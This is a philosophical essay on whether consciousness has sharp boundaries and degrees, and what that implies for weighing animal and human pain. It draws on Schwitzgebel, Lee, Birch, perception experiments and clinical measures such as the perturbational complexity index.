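Suppose the law relates experience to a precise physical quantity, *q*. Property dualism does not settle how experience depends on *q*. The following table compares three possible laws, with invented values of *q* for a worm, a mouse and a person.

| Amount of experience | Worm (*q* = 5) | Mouse (*q* = 20) | Person (*q* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if *q* is at least 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
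| Equal to *q* | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| *q* minus 10, but never below 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

None of these laws produces borderline cases, because *q* always has an exact value, but only the first makes the mouse and the person equal.

The "amount" in the table could be how conscious a creature is. If so, the second and third laws contradict the claim that no conscious creature is more conscious than another, and the mouse might have a lower *c* in the earlier formula. Or the amount could be the intensity of the strongest pain a creature can feel. The mouse and the person could then have the same *c*, but the mouse's worst pain would still count for less than the person's.

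Goff's worry about arbitrary laws is most serious for the first law. The particle that brings *q* up to 10 would take a creature from no experience to as much as any creature can have. Under the other two laws, the same particle would make only a tiny difference. A property dualist who wants to say that all conscious creatures are equally conscious therefore has to defend the most abrupt of the three laws, and the claim that experience is non-physical gives no reason to prefer it.

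## Is there a sharp line between conscious and not conscious?

A property dualist can give consciousness a sharp boundary by proposing a suitable law of nature. Physicalists can't do this, because on their view the boundary of consciousness is the boundary of some physical or computational process, and few such processes have exact boundaries. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues on this basis in *Borderline consciousness* that consciousness has borderline cases. If some of those cases are whole creatures, the first premise of the argument for equal weight is false.

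### Four options

Schwitzgebel starts with a list of candidates that includes frogs, garden snails, honeybees, jellyfish, sea sponges and coral. He doesn't try to work out which of them are conscious, but he points out that any answer must take one of four forms:

1. Nothing is conscious (eliminativism).
2. Everything is conscious (panpsychism).
3. Some things are conscious and others are not, with a sharp line between them (saltation, meaning a leap).
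4. Some things are conscious and others are not, with borderline cases in between (indeterminacy).

Someone who accepts the third option might think that one species of toad has just enough of whatever consciousness requires, while an almost identical species falls just short. Or they might think that only humans are conscious, and that the sharp line falls between *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*. On the fourth option, the grey area might contain only jellyfish and their relatives, or it might stretch from jellyfish to lizards.

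Schwitzgebel's earlier blog version, *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021), listed "only human beings are determinately conscious" in place of the first option. That list was less tidy, because someone who thinks only humans are conscious still has to say whether the line between humans and their ancestors was sharp.

Schwitzgebel argues that the first two options mostly postpone the question of where the line falls. A panpsychist who thinks that every electron is conscious still has to say which combinations of particles are conscious. If all of them are, however scattered, then each particle in a person's body belongs to an enormous number of conscious subjects. With 10⁸⁰ particles in the observable universe, that number has about 10⁷⁹ digits. Most panpsychists will prefer to say that a human brain forms a subject and a random scattering of particles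 doesn't, but then they must choose between a sharp line and borderline cases. Eliminativists face the same choice about whatever property they put in place of consciousness.

### Why physical theories suggest borderline cases

The main argument is aimed at naturalists, who think consciousness arises from biological or functional processes of the kind that scientists study. Schwitzgebel compares consciousness to baldness, which depends on something graded, chiefly the number of hairs, so that no single hair makes the difference. By contrast, an electron in a hydrogen atom, leaving aside quantum superpositions, is either in its lowest energy state or in some other state, with no intermediate cases.

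On most naturalistic theories, consciousness depends on something that comes in degrees, as baldness depends on how much hair a person has. Daniel Dennett, for example, compared consciousness to fame. On his view, a mental state is conscious if enough other systems in the brain, such as those for memory, speech and planning, can use it. But fame comes in degrees, and the theory doesn't explain why any particular amount of it, among any particular systems, should be the cut-off.

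Global workspace theory also allows borderline cases. Even jellyfish and snails use neural signals to coordinate whole-body movements, and it is unclear whether that amounts to a workspace. Engineers could also build artificial systems whose parts share information to varying degrees, so an artificial workspace might broadcast information only partially.

Other researchers tie consciousness to certain kinds of learning. One is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect two events separated by a gap in time. This leaves open how long a gap the animal must be able to bridge, and with which senses. Attention and self-representation raise similar questions, and so does having a brain, since some animals have clusters of neurons that barely count as brains.

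Consciousness could depend on something that comes in degrees and still have no borderline cases. Weight comes in degrees, but weighing more than exactly ten kilograms is a sharp property. The argument for borderline cases therefore also needs the claim that naturalistic theories give no reason to draw the line at an exact value, and some theories might give one. For example, if any Φ (integrated information) above zero makes a system conscious, there is a natural place for the line, but some very simple systems will count as conscious.

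Schwitzgebel argues that when a series of tiny steps leads from a nonconscious case to a conscious one, we should by default expect borderline cases along the way, unless there is evidence of a sudden change in exactly the right place. He considers two ways of defending a sharp line.

### A sudden change

Consciousness might begin suddenly even if the brain changes that lead to it are gradual, just as cooling water stays liquid until it freezes. An animal's workspace could grow bit by bit without the animal feeling anything, until one last neural connection made it conscious. Schwitzgebel calls this the "Perfectly Sharp Phase Transition View".

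Changes in the brain take time, just as the freezing of water and the snapping of a beam do. Anyone who denies that there could be even a millisecond of borderline consciousness therefore needs a boundary sharper than any ordinary brain process.

He then poses a dilemma. When water freezes, many of its properties change together. You can rest a coin on the ice, or bruise your toe by dropping a block of it. If consciousness begins in a similar way, many features of the brain and behaviour should change at the same moment.

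Dreamers are already conscious, so consciousness does not start with waking, even though many things change at once when people wake up. They open their eyes, their brain waves change and they become better at forming long-term memories. Consciousness does not start with REM sleep either. REM is the stage with the longest and most story-like dreams, but people often report dreams from other stages too. People are apparently sometimes conscious under general anaesthesia, and different brain networks change at different times. Animals' abilities fall roughly on a continuum. Nobody has found a moment at which a fetus or an infant suddenly changes in every relevant way.

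A defender of the sharp line could reply that consciousness begins suddenly even though little else changes. Schwitzgebel thinks this would make consciousness almost epiphenomenal, meaning it would have hardly any effects. It would also separate consciousness from the process meant to explain it, since information sharing might increase by a tiny amount while consciousness went from absent to fully present. Researchers could not detect the change, because the behaviour, reports and brain activity they rely on might all stay much the same.

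The evidence against a sudden change from not conscious to conscious is incomplete, especially since researchers disagree about which changes to look for. But the sharp-line view implies that no creature is ever a borderline case, so a single gradual transition into consciousness, in any species, would refute it.

### The luminous penny

A sharp line between conscious and not conscious looks less strange if the experience just past it is minimal. Having a penny is different from having no money, but a penny buys hardly anything. Likewise, a sea anemone might have a barely felt urge to withdraw from something harmful and no other experience, while a person has detailed experiences in several senses at once. Schwitzgebel calls this the "Luminous Penny View". He illustrates it with an image that *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* credits to the philosopher Charles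 Siewert. In it, your visual field gradually shrinks to a tiny grey dot, which then disappears with no in-between stage.

If consciousness begins with a tiny amount of experience, its onset need not involve a large change in the brain, so the evidence from sleep and anaesthesia is no longer a problem. But it is hard to find a creature with so little experience. A lizard has sophisticated vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. Ants and snails have fairly rich senses too. Chalmers followed this line of thought down to the thermostat, which registers only whether a room is too cold. Schwitzgebel concludes that a defender of the view must either come close to panpsychism or find an animal with rich senses but only a tiny amount of experience.

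This is the less convincing half of his argument, because rich senses do not guarantee rich experience. If global workspace theory is right, a lizard might use detailed visual information to catch flies while only a trace of it reached a very small workspace. But a workspace theorist who argued this would still have to explain why experience first appears at an exact point, even though the workspace develops gradually.

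The luminous penny view also requires experience to come in amounts, with a complex experience involving more consciousness than a simple one. If that amount is how conscious the creature is, the view preserves the first premise of the argument for equal weight by giving up the second.

### Can anyone imagine a borderline case?

Many philosophers reject borderline cases of consciousness because they can't imagine one. We can imagine that a snail has some faint experience, or that it has none. But if we try to imagine what being in between would be like for the snail, we imagine an experience, and a snail with an experience is determinately conscious. Memories of waking up don't give us an example of a borderline case either, because a hazy, confused state already feels like something.

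Schwitzgebel finds this objection appealing, but he thinks it rests on a paradoxical demand. To imagine a state from the inside is to imagine what it is like. A borderline state is not determinately like anything, so nobody could imagine one in this way even if such states were common. He compares the demand to looking for borderline bald men through a filter that shows only determinately bald men, a search that would fail however many borderline cases there were.

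Borderline consciousness involves no contradiction, unlike a four-sided triangle. Schwitzgebel compares it to imaginary numbers. Physicists use these numbers all the time, though a schoolchild may complain that nobody can count 3*i* sheep, where *i* is the square root of minus one.

With the right theory, scientists could get used to borderline consciousness. Suppose they knew that a workspace of 5,000 units makes a creature determinately conscious, that one of 4,000 units does not, and that there is no sudden change between the two sizes. They could then study creatures with 4,300 or 4,600 units without imagining what it is like to be one.

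Antony and Simon turn the objection into arguments about what competent speakers can understand. Schwitzgebel replies that people may have only a partial grasp of the concept of consciousness. In 1500, people knew gold and living things mainly from examples. They might have thought that lead shades gradually into gold, and that a sharp line divides the living from the lifeless. The reverse turned out to be closer to the truth, but their words still referred to real things.

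Another difficulty is that conscious states don't seem to differ in how close they are to the borderline. If one bald man has slightly more hair than another, he is closer to the borderline of baldness, but each conscious state seems to be simply conscious. Schwitzgebel has two possible answers. The first is that familiar conscious states might all be equally clear cases, just as cars, trucks and bicycles all seem to be equally clear cases of vehicles, even though a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline case. The second is that less vivid or less accessible experiences really are closer to the borderline. Only the second suggests that consciousness has degrees as well as borderline cases, and he prefers not to rely on it.

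The objection's strength depends on how much introspection can reveal about the nature of consciousness. Schwitzgebel thinks it reveals too little to rule out borderline cases. But he acknowledges that someone certain that such cases are impossible could accept the rest of his argument and reject naturalism instead. Goff, who thinks that attending to an experience reveals its essence, has good reason to do so.

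### Carruthers, Tye and Hall

In *Human and Animal Minds* (2019), Peter Carruthers holds that each human mental state either is conscious or isn't, but that for many animals there is no fact of the matter about whether they are conscious. He accepts global workspace theory. Many animals have something like a human workspace, but the resemblance is greater in some species than in others. People form the concept of consciousness from their own case, and Carruthers thinks nothing settles whether it applies to a mind that only partly resembles theirs.

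Papineau also thinks that the concept of consciousness leaves some cases unsettled. Schwitzgebel quotes his example, in which Inuit speakers have a word for whale oil and someone introduces a petroleum product that looks and works just like it. There may be no answer to whether the word applies to the new product, because nobody has settled whether the word refers to a substance from whales or to anything with the same appearance and use. This differs from baldness, where the question is where to draw a line along a scale.

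Schwitzgebel doubts that "conscious" is unsettled in the way the word for whale oil is, because he thinks all clear examples of consciousness share one obvious property. But his own argument would still work if "conscious" were unsettled in that way, as long as each property the word might refer to had its own borderline cases. On both Carruthers's view and Schwitzgebel's, it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that certain animals are conscious. Carruthers therefore has to reject the first premise of the argument for equal weight, even though he thinks human experience is all-or-nothing.

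In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Michael Tye argues that if consciousness is physical it must be vague, because brain states and functional organisation are vague. But he also accepts that nobody can conceive of a borderline case. He tries to reconcile these claims by separating out one element of consciousness, which he calls consciousness*. This is a basic inner property of all matter, and it has no borderline cases. An animal is conscious when matter with this property has the right organisation, roughly the kind that broadcasts information through a brain. It can be vague whether an animal has that organisation, and therefore whether it is conscious.

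Schwitzgebel criticizes Tye for adding a new fundamental property to nature to meet an objection that has a simpler answer. The sharp element also gives little support to equal moral weight. A person, a snail and a stone all consist of matter that has it, so it does not separate conscious creatures from everything else. Tye has also withdrawn his old example of the fading sound. He now thinks the listener hears something throughout and, by the end, hears silence.

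In "Is Consciousness Vague?", Geoffrey Hall criticises Antony and Simon on different grounds. According to Schwitzgebel, Hall relies mainly on the logic of vagueness and on the relation between vagueness and knowledge. So defenders of borderline cases have replies besides the one about imagination.

### Experiments on sudden and gradual perception

Psychologists have tested whether people become aware of an image suddenly or gradually. Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene (2004) used the attentional blink, an effect in which people looking for two targets in a rapid stream of items often miss the second if it appears within about half a second of the first.

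Participants rated the second target's visibility on a 21-point scale labeled only at the ends, and their ratings clustered near those ends. During the attentional blink, they either saw the target about as well as at other times or did not detect it at all. Sergent and Dehaene concluded that an abrupt change in brain activity separates conscious from unconscious perception, as some versions of global workspace theory predict.

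The spread of the ratings matters because an average can mislead. If the average visibility of a target is 50 out of 100, participants might half-see it every time, or see it perfectly on half the trials and miss it completely on the rest. *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon* (Windey and Cleeremans, 2015) discusses how researchers have read straight-line results as evidence of gradual awareness and curved ones as evidence of all-or-none awareness. But the average can rise smoothly even when every perception is all-or-none, if a stronger image just makes participants more likely to see it fully.

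In *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006) compared methods of reporting and argued, contrary to Sergent and Dehaene, that conscious perception has several levels. Overgaard had helped to develop the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four points: no experience, a brief glimpse of something unidentifiable, an almost clear experience and a clear experience.

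*The Perceptual Awareness Scale* (Overgaard and Sandberg, 2021) describes how volunteers designed the scale. Researchers briefly showed them geometric figures, each followed by a second image that made it harder to see. The volunteers tried to identify each figure's shape, colour and position, and rated how clearly they had seen each one. They could use any number of levels from two to a hundred for these ratings. Some began with six but found that they couldn't distinguish them all, and everyone ended up with four.

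The number of response options can change an experiment's apparent result. People who can answer only "seen" or "unseen" may count a glimpse as unseen. On a two-point scale, participants who denied seeing a figure often identified it correctly, which suggested a great deal of unconscious perception. On the four-point scale, those who chose "no experience" identified the figure no better than chance.

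Participants sometimes choose the middle levels less often than the extremes, though. In a pilot test described by Overgaard and Sandberg, participants saw shapes for 33 to 100 milliseconds. They used each of the two middle levels on about one trial in six, and each of the extremes on about one in three. The experimenters then merged the middle levels into one.

Michel, in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, doubts that the scale measures levels of consciousness at all. A thermometer measures temperature only because the height of its mercury varies with temperature. But clarity may vary for reasons unrelated to how conscious someone is. A person might be fully conscious of a blurry shape, so a low rating could mean that they perceive something faint or imprecise. The scale cannot distinguish this from a lower level of consciousness.

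Overgaard and Sandberg reply that this criticism presupposes some version of higher-order theory, on which being aware of a perception is separate from the perception itself. They suggest that an experience may consist only of its perceptual qualities. When you see someone far away, the face may be blurred while the person's position and outline are clear, and there need not be any further fact about how strongly you are aware of them. Skóra and colleagues (2021), in *No validity without a theory*, also argue that Michel's criticism depends on theoretical assumptions that defenders of the scale probably don't share.

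Some researchers avoid ratings by asking people to reproduce what they saw, for example by picking a colour from a wheel, and analysing their errors. *The Attentional Blink Reveals the Probabilistic Nature of Discrete Conscious Perception* supports the all-or-none view. Changing the delay between two targets changed how likely people were to see the second one, but not how precisely they perceived it.

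*Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* supports the gradual view, with data from 112 adults on four tasks, including the attentional blink. A model in which the strength of perception varies along a single continuum easily accounted for the results of all four. The disagreement is partly about whether large errors are guesses by people who saw nothing or the result of a very weak signal.

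Brain recordings suggest how a sudden change could occur. For *The threshold for conscious report* (2018), van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues trained monkeys to look for a faint circle that appeared for 50 milliseconds on half the trials. After a 450-millisecond delay, the monkeys moved their eyes to where the circle had been, or to a dot elsewhere if they had seen no circle. The researchers compared trials on which monkeys reported a circle with trials on which they missed an equally faint one.

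In one study, when monkeys missed the circles that were hardest to see, 46 percent of the usual activity remained in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 14 percent in V4, a later visual area. When they missed the easiest circles, 83 percent remained in V4, but only 22 percent in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Faint signals thus tended to fade early, while stronger ones got further before fading. In V4, an easy circle that a monkey missed produced at least as much activity as a hard one that it reported, so activity there did not determine whether the monkey would respond.

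van Vugt and colleagues explain their results with a model of "ignition". Once activity in the higher areas passes a threshold, those areas keep exciting one another, and the activity sustains itself. But the monkeys could give only yes-or-no answers, and some of their prefrontal activity presumably came from planning an eye movement. Cohen et al. (2024) apply a stricter test for linking a brain signal to awareness. The signal should show the same split between seen and unseen images even when people watch without reporting anything.

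### From perception to whole creatures

Even if every experiment had shown a sudden transition, borderline cases would still be possible. Schwitzgebel accepts that abrupt transitions may be typical of human perception, and denies only that every transition in every creature is perfectly sharp. Even in the model of ignition, activity is a continuous quantity, so it passes through intermediate values as it rises. A process that is abrupt in adult humans and monkeys could also be gradual in a snail or a fetus.

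The experiments also use subjects who are already conscious. Someone who misses a target during the attentional blink is still awake and watching the rest of the stream. The results concern how one more item enters that person's experience, and we can learn much less from them about how a creature comes to have any experience at all.

Evidence of gradual perception does not establish borderline cases either. A brief glimpse is already an experience, so a glimpse and a clear view are both definitely conscious states. Only a state between no experience and a glimpse could be borderline. Overgaard and Sandberg report that participants most often confuse these two levels when they begin using the scale. But that may show only that the two are hard to tell apart, since participants improve with instruction and practice.

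Which cases are borderline depends on which theory of consciousness is true. Schwitzgebel suggests that some social mammals and birds might be borderline if consciousness requires sophisticated self-representation. If it requires the flexible learning that bees show and sea hares apparently lack, land snails and slugs are better candidates. A human fetus may also pass through a borderline stage.

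Possible borderline cases of consciousness within a conscious person include the feeling of their shoes when they aren't attending to their feet, and the experience of images at the limit of perception. When a second image quickly follows the first, most people see the first if it lasts 200 milliseconds and miss it if it lasts 30. At some duration in between, the experience of it might be borderline conscious. In a person, such a state may last only a moment, but a borderline conscious snail would never be determinately conscious, which makes its moral status much harder to settle.

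## Can one creature be more conscious than another?

The argument for equal weight could still hold if a few creatures, such as some snails, were borderline cases of consciousness, but it depends on its second premise, that no conscious creature is more conscious than another. Some philosophers think this premise is trivially true because the phrase "more conscious" makes no sense when applied to phenomenal consciousness. If they are right, nobody can discount a mouse's pain because the mouse is less conscious than a person.

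### The determinacy objection

The philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen made this objection in "Are There Levels of Consciousness?" (2016). According to Lopez's *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness* (2024), they argue that a conscious creature must have a subjective point of view, and that points of view don't come in degrees. The Brains Blog's *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) makes a similar argument. A patient may be only partly awake as the anaesthetic takes effect, but there is definitely something it is like to be partly awake. On this view, wakefulness and perception come in degrees, but consciousness does not.

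Lee replies by comparing consciousness to mass, which comes in degrees but has no borderline cases. Similarly, there might always be a definite fact about whether a creature has a point of view, even though some creatures that have one are more conscious than others. The objection therefore leaves open whether consciousness comes in degrees, since it counts only against borderline cases.

The objection's premises are also open to doubt. Lopez mentions meditators who report states with no sense of a subject separate from what is experienced. If those reports are accurate, consciousness may not require a point of view in the relevant sense. Points of view might also vary, from a bare first-person perspective to one that includes thoughts about oneself.

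The dispute is partly about the word "conscious". Some adjectives, such as "prime", do not allow comparison, since no number is more prime than another. "Tall" does, and how tall someone must be to count as tall depends on the context. "Bent" also allows comparison, but a rod counts as bent if it has any bend at all. Linguists call words like "bent" minimal-standard gradable adjectives, and Lee and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'* that "conscious" sometimes works this way. If so, a creature with any consciousness counts as conscious, but it can still make sense to say that one creature is more conscious than another.

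They also respond to the objection that many comparisons sound wrong when people phrase them in terms of "what it's like". For example, nobody says that there is more something it is like to be a dog than to be a bee. The distinction between the light and the room suggests one explanation. Lee can make sense of one creature having more of whatever makes it feel some way at all, but he finds it harder to understand how the particular way one creature feels could be greater than the way another feels.

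Grammar can show only that it makes sense to call one creature more conscious than another, not that any two creatures actually differ in this way. Similarly, "more bent" would still make sense if every rod had the same bend.

### The ordering objection

Even if the comparison makes sense, real animals may differ in too many ways for anyone to rank them. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) argue in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* that researchers should give each species a profile across five dimensions instead of a place on a single scale.

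Perceptual richness is the level of detail in what an animal consciously perceives, and it can differ from one sense to another. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans do, but less detailed visual experiences. Evaluative richness concerns feelings that are good or bad. In one experiment, rats had to enter a cold chamber to reach a sugar solution, and they tolerated lower temperatures for sweeter solutions. This suggests they compare different needs on a common scale. Iguanas and hermit crabs make similar trade-offs, but nobody has yet compared how finely different species make them.

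The third dimension is unity, or how far an animal's experiences at a given time belong to a single perspective. Birds have no corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of a mammal's cortex. Pigeons that learn a task with one eye usually cannot do it with the other if the image falls in the upper or side part of their view. Birch and colleagues ask whether a bird might be a pair of cooperating subjects, and whether an octopus, whose arms act partly on their own, might have as many as nine perspectives. They don't think the evidence settles either question.

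Integration across time ranges from experiencing a continuous stream to remembering the past and planning for the future, as scrub-jays seem to do when they decide where to store food. Self-consciousness ranges from telling one's own movements apart from changes in the world to recognising oneself as the subject of one's experiences. Apes, dolphins, elephants and magpies have reportedly recognised a mark on their own bodies in a mirror. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish, has reportedly done so too, though that result is controversial.

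Birch and colleagues think that, on this framework, asking whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". Any single scale would leave out something important.

Lee replies, and Lopez agrees, that a property can come in degrees even if only some pairs can be ranked. Health has many dimensions too. There may be no answer to whether someone with asthma is healthier than someone with a bad knee, but both are healthier than someone dying of heart failure.

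The scores below are invented. Suppose one creature is more conscious than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

| | Human | Octopus | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness (touch) | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Evaluative richness | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Unity | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Integration across time | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Self-consciousness | 9 | 3 | 2 |

The five dimensions give what mathematicians call a partial ordering. They do not rank the human against the octopus, because the octopus scores higher on touch and the human scores higher on the other four. But both score higher than the fish on all five, so both are more conscious than the fish.

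Someone could force a complete ranking by adding up the scores. With equal weights, the human gets 40, the octopus 26 and the fish 12. But if touch counts ten times as much as each of the other dimensions, the octopus gets 98 and the human 85. The fish comes last whatever positive weights we choose. A partial ordering keeps only comparisons like this one, which don't depend on the weights.

Such comparisons may be rare. If the fish scored 6 for unity instead of 3, it would no longer rank below the octopus, though it would still rank below the human. The more dimensions there are, the more likely that each of two animals will score higher than the other on at least one.

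A single ranked pair would still make the second premise false, but we would not know how much less to count the fish's pain. In the earlier formula, a creature's *c* could be a tenth of a person's only if consciousness had a scale on which one amount could be a tenth of another. A partial ordering has no such scale, and even a complete ranking might not have one, just as we can know the order in which runners finished a race without knowing their times.

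A deeper problem is that the five dimensions may measure how animals' experiences differ, rather than how conscious the animals are. Lee thinks experiences can differ in countless ways, but that only a few of those differences, if any, are differences in what makes a creature feel some way at all. A scrub-jay that plans its meals may have a different kind of experience from a fish that doesn't, without being more conscious. If so, the profiles aren't evidence for or against degrees of consciousness.

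### What would count as a degree of consciousness?

In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee proposes a test for whether some quantity is a creature's degree of consciousness. Call the quantity *d*. It must meet three conditions:

1. Being conscious just is having a *d* above zero.
2. If two creatures differ in *d*, what it is like to be them also differs.
3. The order of the values of *d* matches an order of felt similarity.

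The first condition rules out brain size, because a brain in a deep coma still has mass. It also rules out the intensity of pain, because someone enjoying a blue sky is conscious but may feel no pain. Lee raises a related problem with measuring consciousness by the size of the room. A completely dark room still has a size, so by that measure a creature that felt nothing could have a positive degree of consciousness.

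The second condition requires *d* to make a difference to experience. Suppose some of a brain's neurons are spares that do nothing unless others die. If removing them wouldn't change experience at all, the brain's *d* can't be its number of neurons.

The third condition is that if three creatures have *d* values of 1, 2 and 3, the second creature's experience should, in some respect, be more like each of the others' than theirs are like each other. Hues differ without meeting this condition. We can number them from 0 to 360 by their position on the colour wheel, but a higher number does not mean more hue, and a hue at 359 looks almost the same as a hue at 1.

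### Applying the test to theories

If Lee is right that most theories imply degrees, each of those theories must supply a quantity that passes the test.

Ordinary experiences may consist of many small ones. Andrew Y. Lee argues, in work summarised on his PhilPeople page, that the experiences we notice can have a microstructure made up of experiences too small for introspection to pick out. We might then take *d* to be the number of small experiences a creature has. A creature would be conscious if and only if it had at least one. Adding a small experience would normally change what it is like to be the creature, even if the creature couldn't tell. And a creature with a thousand small experiences could lie between one with nine hundred and one with eleven hundred. But if adding an exact copy of a small experience made no difference to what it was like to be the creature, the number would fail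 the second condition, and the theory would have to count kinds of small experience instead.

A second possibility is that consciousness is a form of awareness, and that awareness can be stronger or weaker. Higher-order theorists, for example, might say that a mind can represent its own seeing of red more or less strongly. A creature with no awareness of its own states would not be conscious, so the first condition is easy to meet. The second is harder, because a stronger awareness of red must feel different from a weaker one in some way beyond the red looking brighter or sharper. Some researchers deny that experience has any such further strength, as in the dispute over the Perceptual Awareness Scale.

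Lopez defends a related view based on attention. On many theories, consciousness requires attention, and attention comes in degrees. Lopez acknowledges that this doesn't show that consciousness comes in degrees, because something can need a graded cause without being graded itself. A light switch needs a certain amount of pressure, but pressing harder doesn't make the lamp brighter. So Lopez looks for a closer connection between attention and consciousness, first in experiments on the attentional blink. A team led by Anna Eiserbeck found in 2022 that people rated the second of two targets as less visible when it came soon after the first, which left less attention for it. But the ratings might have been lower because what people experienced was fainter, not because they were less conscious of it.

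Lopez therefore turns to features that go beyond the content of a single perception. Attention binds "yellow" and "curved" into the experience of a banana and helps combine information from different senses, so it may make experience more unified. Animals with more sophisticated forms of attention may also have more developed self-awareness. Lopez admits that a critic can still say that these features come in degrees but consciousness itself is all-or-nothing. Lopez's final, more modest proposal is that even if being conscious is all-or-nothing, it may depend on something graded, just as having mass depends on how much mass there is.

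Integrated information theory seems to offer the clearest case for degrees, since its defenders identify the level of consciousness with a number, Φ. On the theory, anything conscious has a Φ above zero. The theory also ties the character of an experience to the causal structure from which Φ is calculated, so systems with different values of Φ should have different experiences. The philosopher Adam Pautz has questioned what this level is. We know what it is like for a pain to get worse or a sound to get louder, but it is unclear what else a subject would notice if Φ doubled. Without an answer, we can't tell whether ranking experiences by Φ matches any ordering by how similar they feel, so Φ might measure something important about a brain without measuring how conscious it is.

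Global workspace theory is harder to classify. If being conscious just means having a workspace, consciousness might not come in degrees, because a workspace that holds more is not more of a workspace. Alternatively, *d* could be the number of brain systems that receive the broadcast. But information that reaches only one or two systems is not globally broadcast, so a creature could have a *d* above zero without being conscious. And broadcasting to one more system, such as one that controls the left foot, might not change how anything feels to the creature. A workspace theorist who believes in degrees needs to choose *d* more carefully.

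Under this test, the dispute therefore depends on the details of each theory. A physicalist can't infer that consciousness comes in degrees just because brains do, and the claim that souls have no parts isn't enough for a dualist to infer that it doesn't.

### Measuring levels in patients

Doctors have talked about levels of consciousness for decades, but their best-known scale, the Glasgow Coma Scale, measures responsiveness. It scores patients from 3 to 15 according to how they open their eyes, speak and move. It is a practical guide to the severity of a brain injury, but it doesn't show that consciousness comes in degrees, because a paralysed patient could be wide awake and score very low.

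Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by measuring the brain directly. Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index in 2013. To measure it, researchers hold a magnetic coil near the patient's head and send a brief pulse into the cortex, while electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response. A computer works out which areas responded and when, and compresses the pattern much as it would compress a file. In deep sleep, the response usually stays near the coil or spreads as a simple wave, so the pattern compresses easily and the index is low. When the patient is awake, different areas respond in different ways over a longer time, so the pattern is harder to compress and the index is higher.

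To find a threshold, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) tested 150 people, 102 healthy and 48 with brain injuries, who could say during the test or afterwards whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions included waking, dreaming sleep and anaesthesia with ketamine, which leaves patients unresponsive, though they often report vivid dreams afterwards. The unconscious conditions included deep sleep and anaesthesia with other drugs, after which people reported no experience. A threshold of 0.31 perfectly separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones.

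The researchers had chosen the threshold to fit those 150 people, so results from other patients were a better test. They examined 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show small and inconsistent signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The index was above the threshold in 36 of them, and in 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no behavioural sign of awareness. Those nine may have been conscious without being able to show it, but since they couldn't report anything, the index alone can't confirm this.

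Magnetic stimulation with brain recording needs specialised equipment and training. In its 2020 guideline on diagnosing these patients, the European Academy of Neurology treated the method as one possible part of a wider assessment, alongside repeated bedside examinations and other brain tests.

Even a very accurate index of this kind might not measure degrees of consciousness. Casarotto and colleagues checked it against whether each person had been conscious, which is a yes-or-no question. That gives a reason to think that someone who scores 0.5 is conscious and someone who scores 0.2 is not, but it doesn't show that someone who scores 0.6 is more conscious than someone who scores 0.4. Similarly, a darker line on a pregnancy test doesn't mean that someone is more pregnant, even though the hormone it detects comes in different amounts.

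As it stands, the index also fails Lee's first condition, because people who later report no experience score above zero. A researcher could subtract 0.31 from every score, but would then need a reason to think the adjusted scores tracked an order of felt similarity.

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen also object to ranking patients on a single scale of consciousness. They suggest that states of consciousness vary in how deeply a person processes what they perceive, from edges and textures to whole objects, and in how widely they can use that information in thought and action. One patient might understand speech but be unable to act on it, while another might reach for objects without understanding speech. Putting both on one scale would hide this difference, which doctors might need to know about to treat them.

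### Would a higher degree add moral weight?

Even if a person has a higher degree of consciousness than a mouse, it doesn't follow that the person's pain counts for more. Consciousness may be what makes pain matter at all, but that doesn't mean pain matters more when the creature feeling it is more conscious.

Lee's views about value fit this reply. *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* argues that being conscious is what makes something a welfare subject, a being for whom things can go well or badly. In an earlier paper, Lee argues that consciousness is neither good nor bad in itself. If both claims are true, extra consciousness would not add value by itself, though it could still matter by changing what the creature feels.

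More consciousness need not mean more suffering, either. If experiences are made up of smaller ones, a person at a concert might have a thousand of these small experiences, ten of which make up a mild headache. A mouse in a trap might have a hundred, sixty of which are painful. If we measure consciousness by the number of small experiences, the person is ten times as conscious as the mouse, but the mouse has six times as many painful experiences.

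Suppose that the person also has sixty painful experiences of the same kinds, along with 940 of music, colour and thought. If their pains feel equally strong, the person's other experiences don't seem to make the pain any worse, and may even distract from it. If the extra consciousness does make the pain feel worse, the pain is more intense. The formula already includes intensity, so raising *c* as well would count the same difference twice.

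Someone could reply that the strength of awareness applies to the pain itself, so that the person is more fully aware of their pain than the mouse is of its own. Lee's second condition implies that this must make some difference to what the experience is like. But if that difference does not make the pain feel more intense or unpleasant, we need a separate moral argument that it makes the pain count for more. The third premise of the argument for equal weight allows such a difference, but it does not establish that more consciousness should increase the pain's moral weight, or by how much.

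*Artificial Persons* (2026) describes a case that counts against the view that a creature's moral standing depends on how strongly it feels. A partially anhedonic human has pleasant and unpleasant experiences but feels them much less strongly than most people do. An insult or injury may therefore hurt this person less, which could be a reason to help someone else first. But it would be hard to accept that this person has lower moral standing than their neighbours, and that even an equally intense pain should count for less when they feel it.

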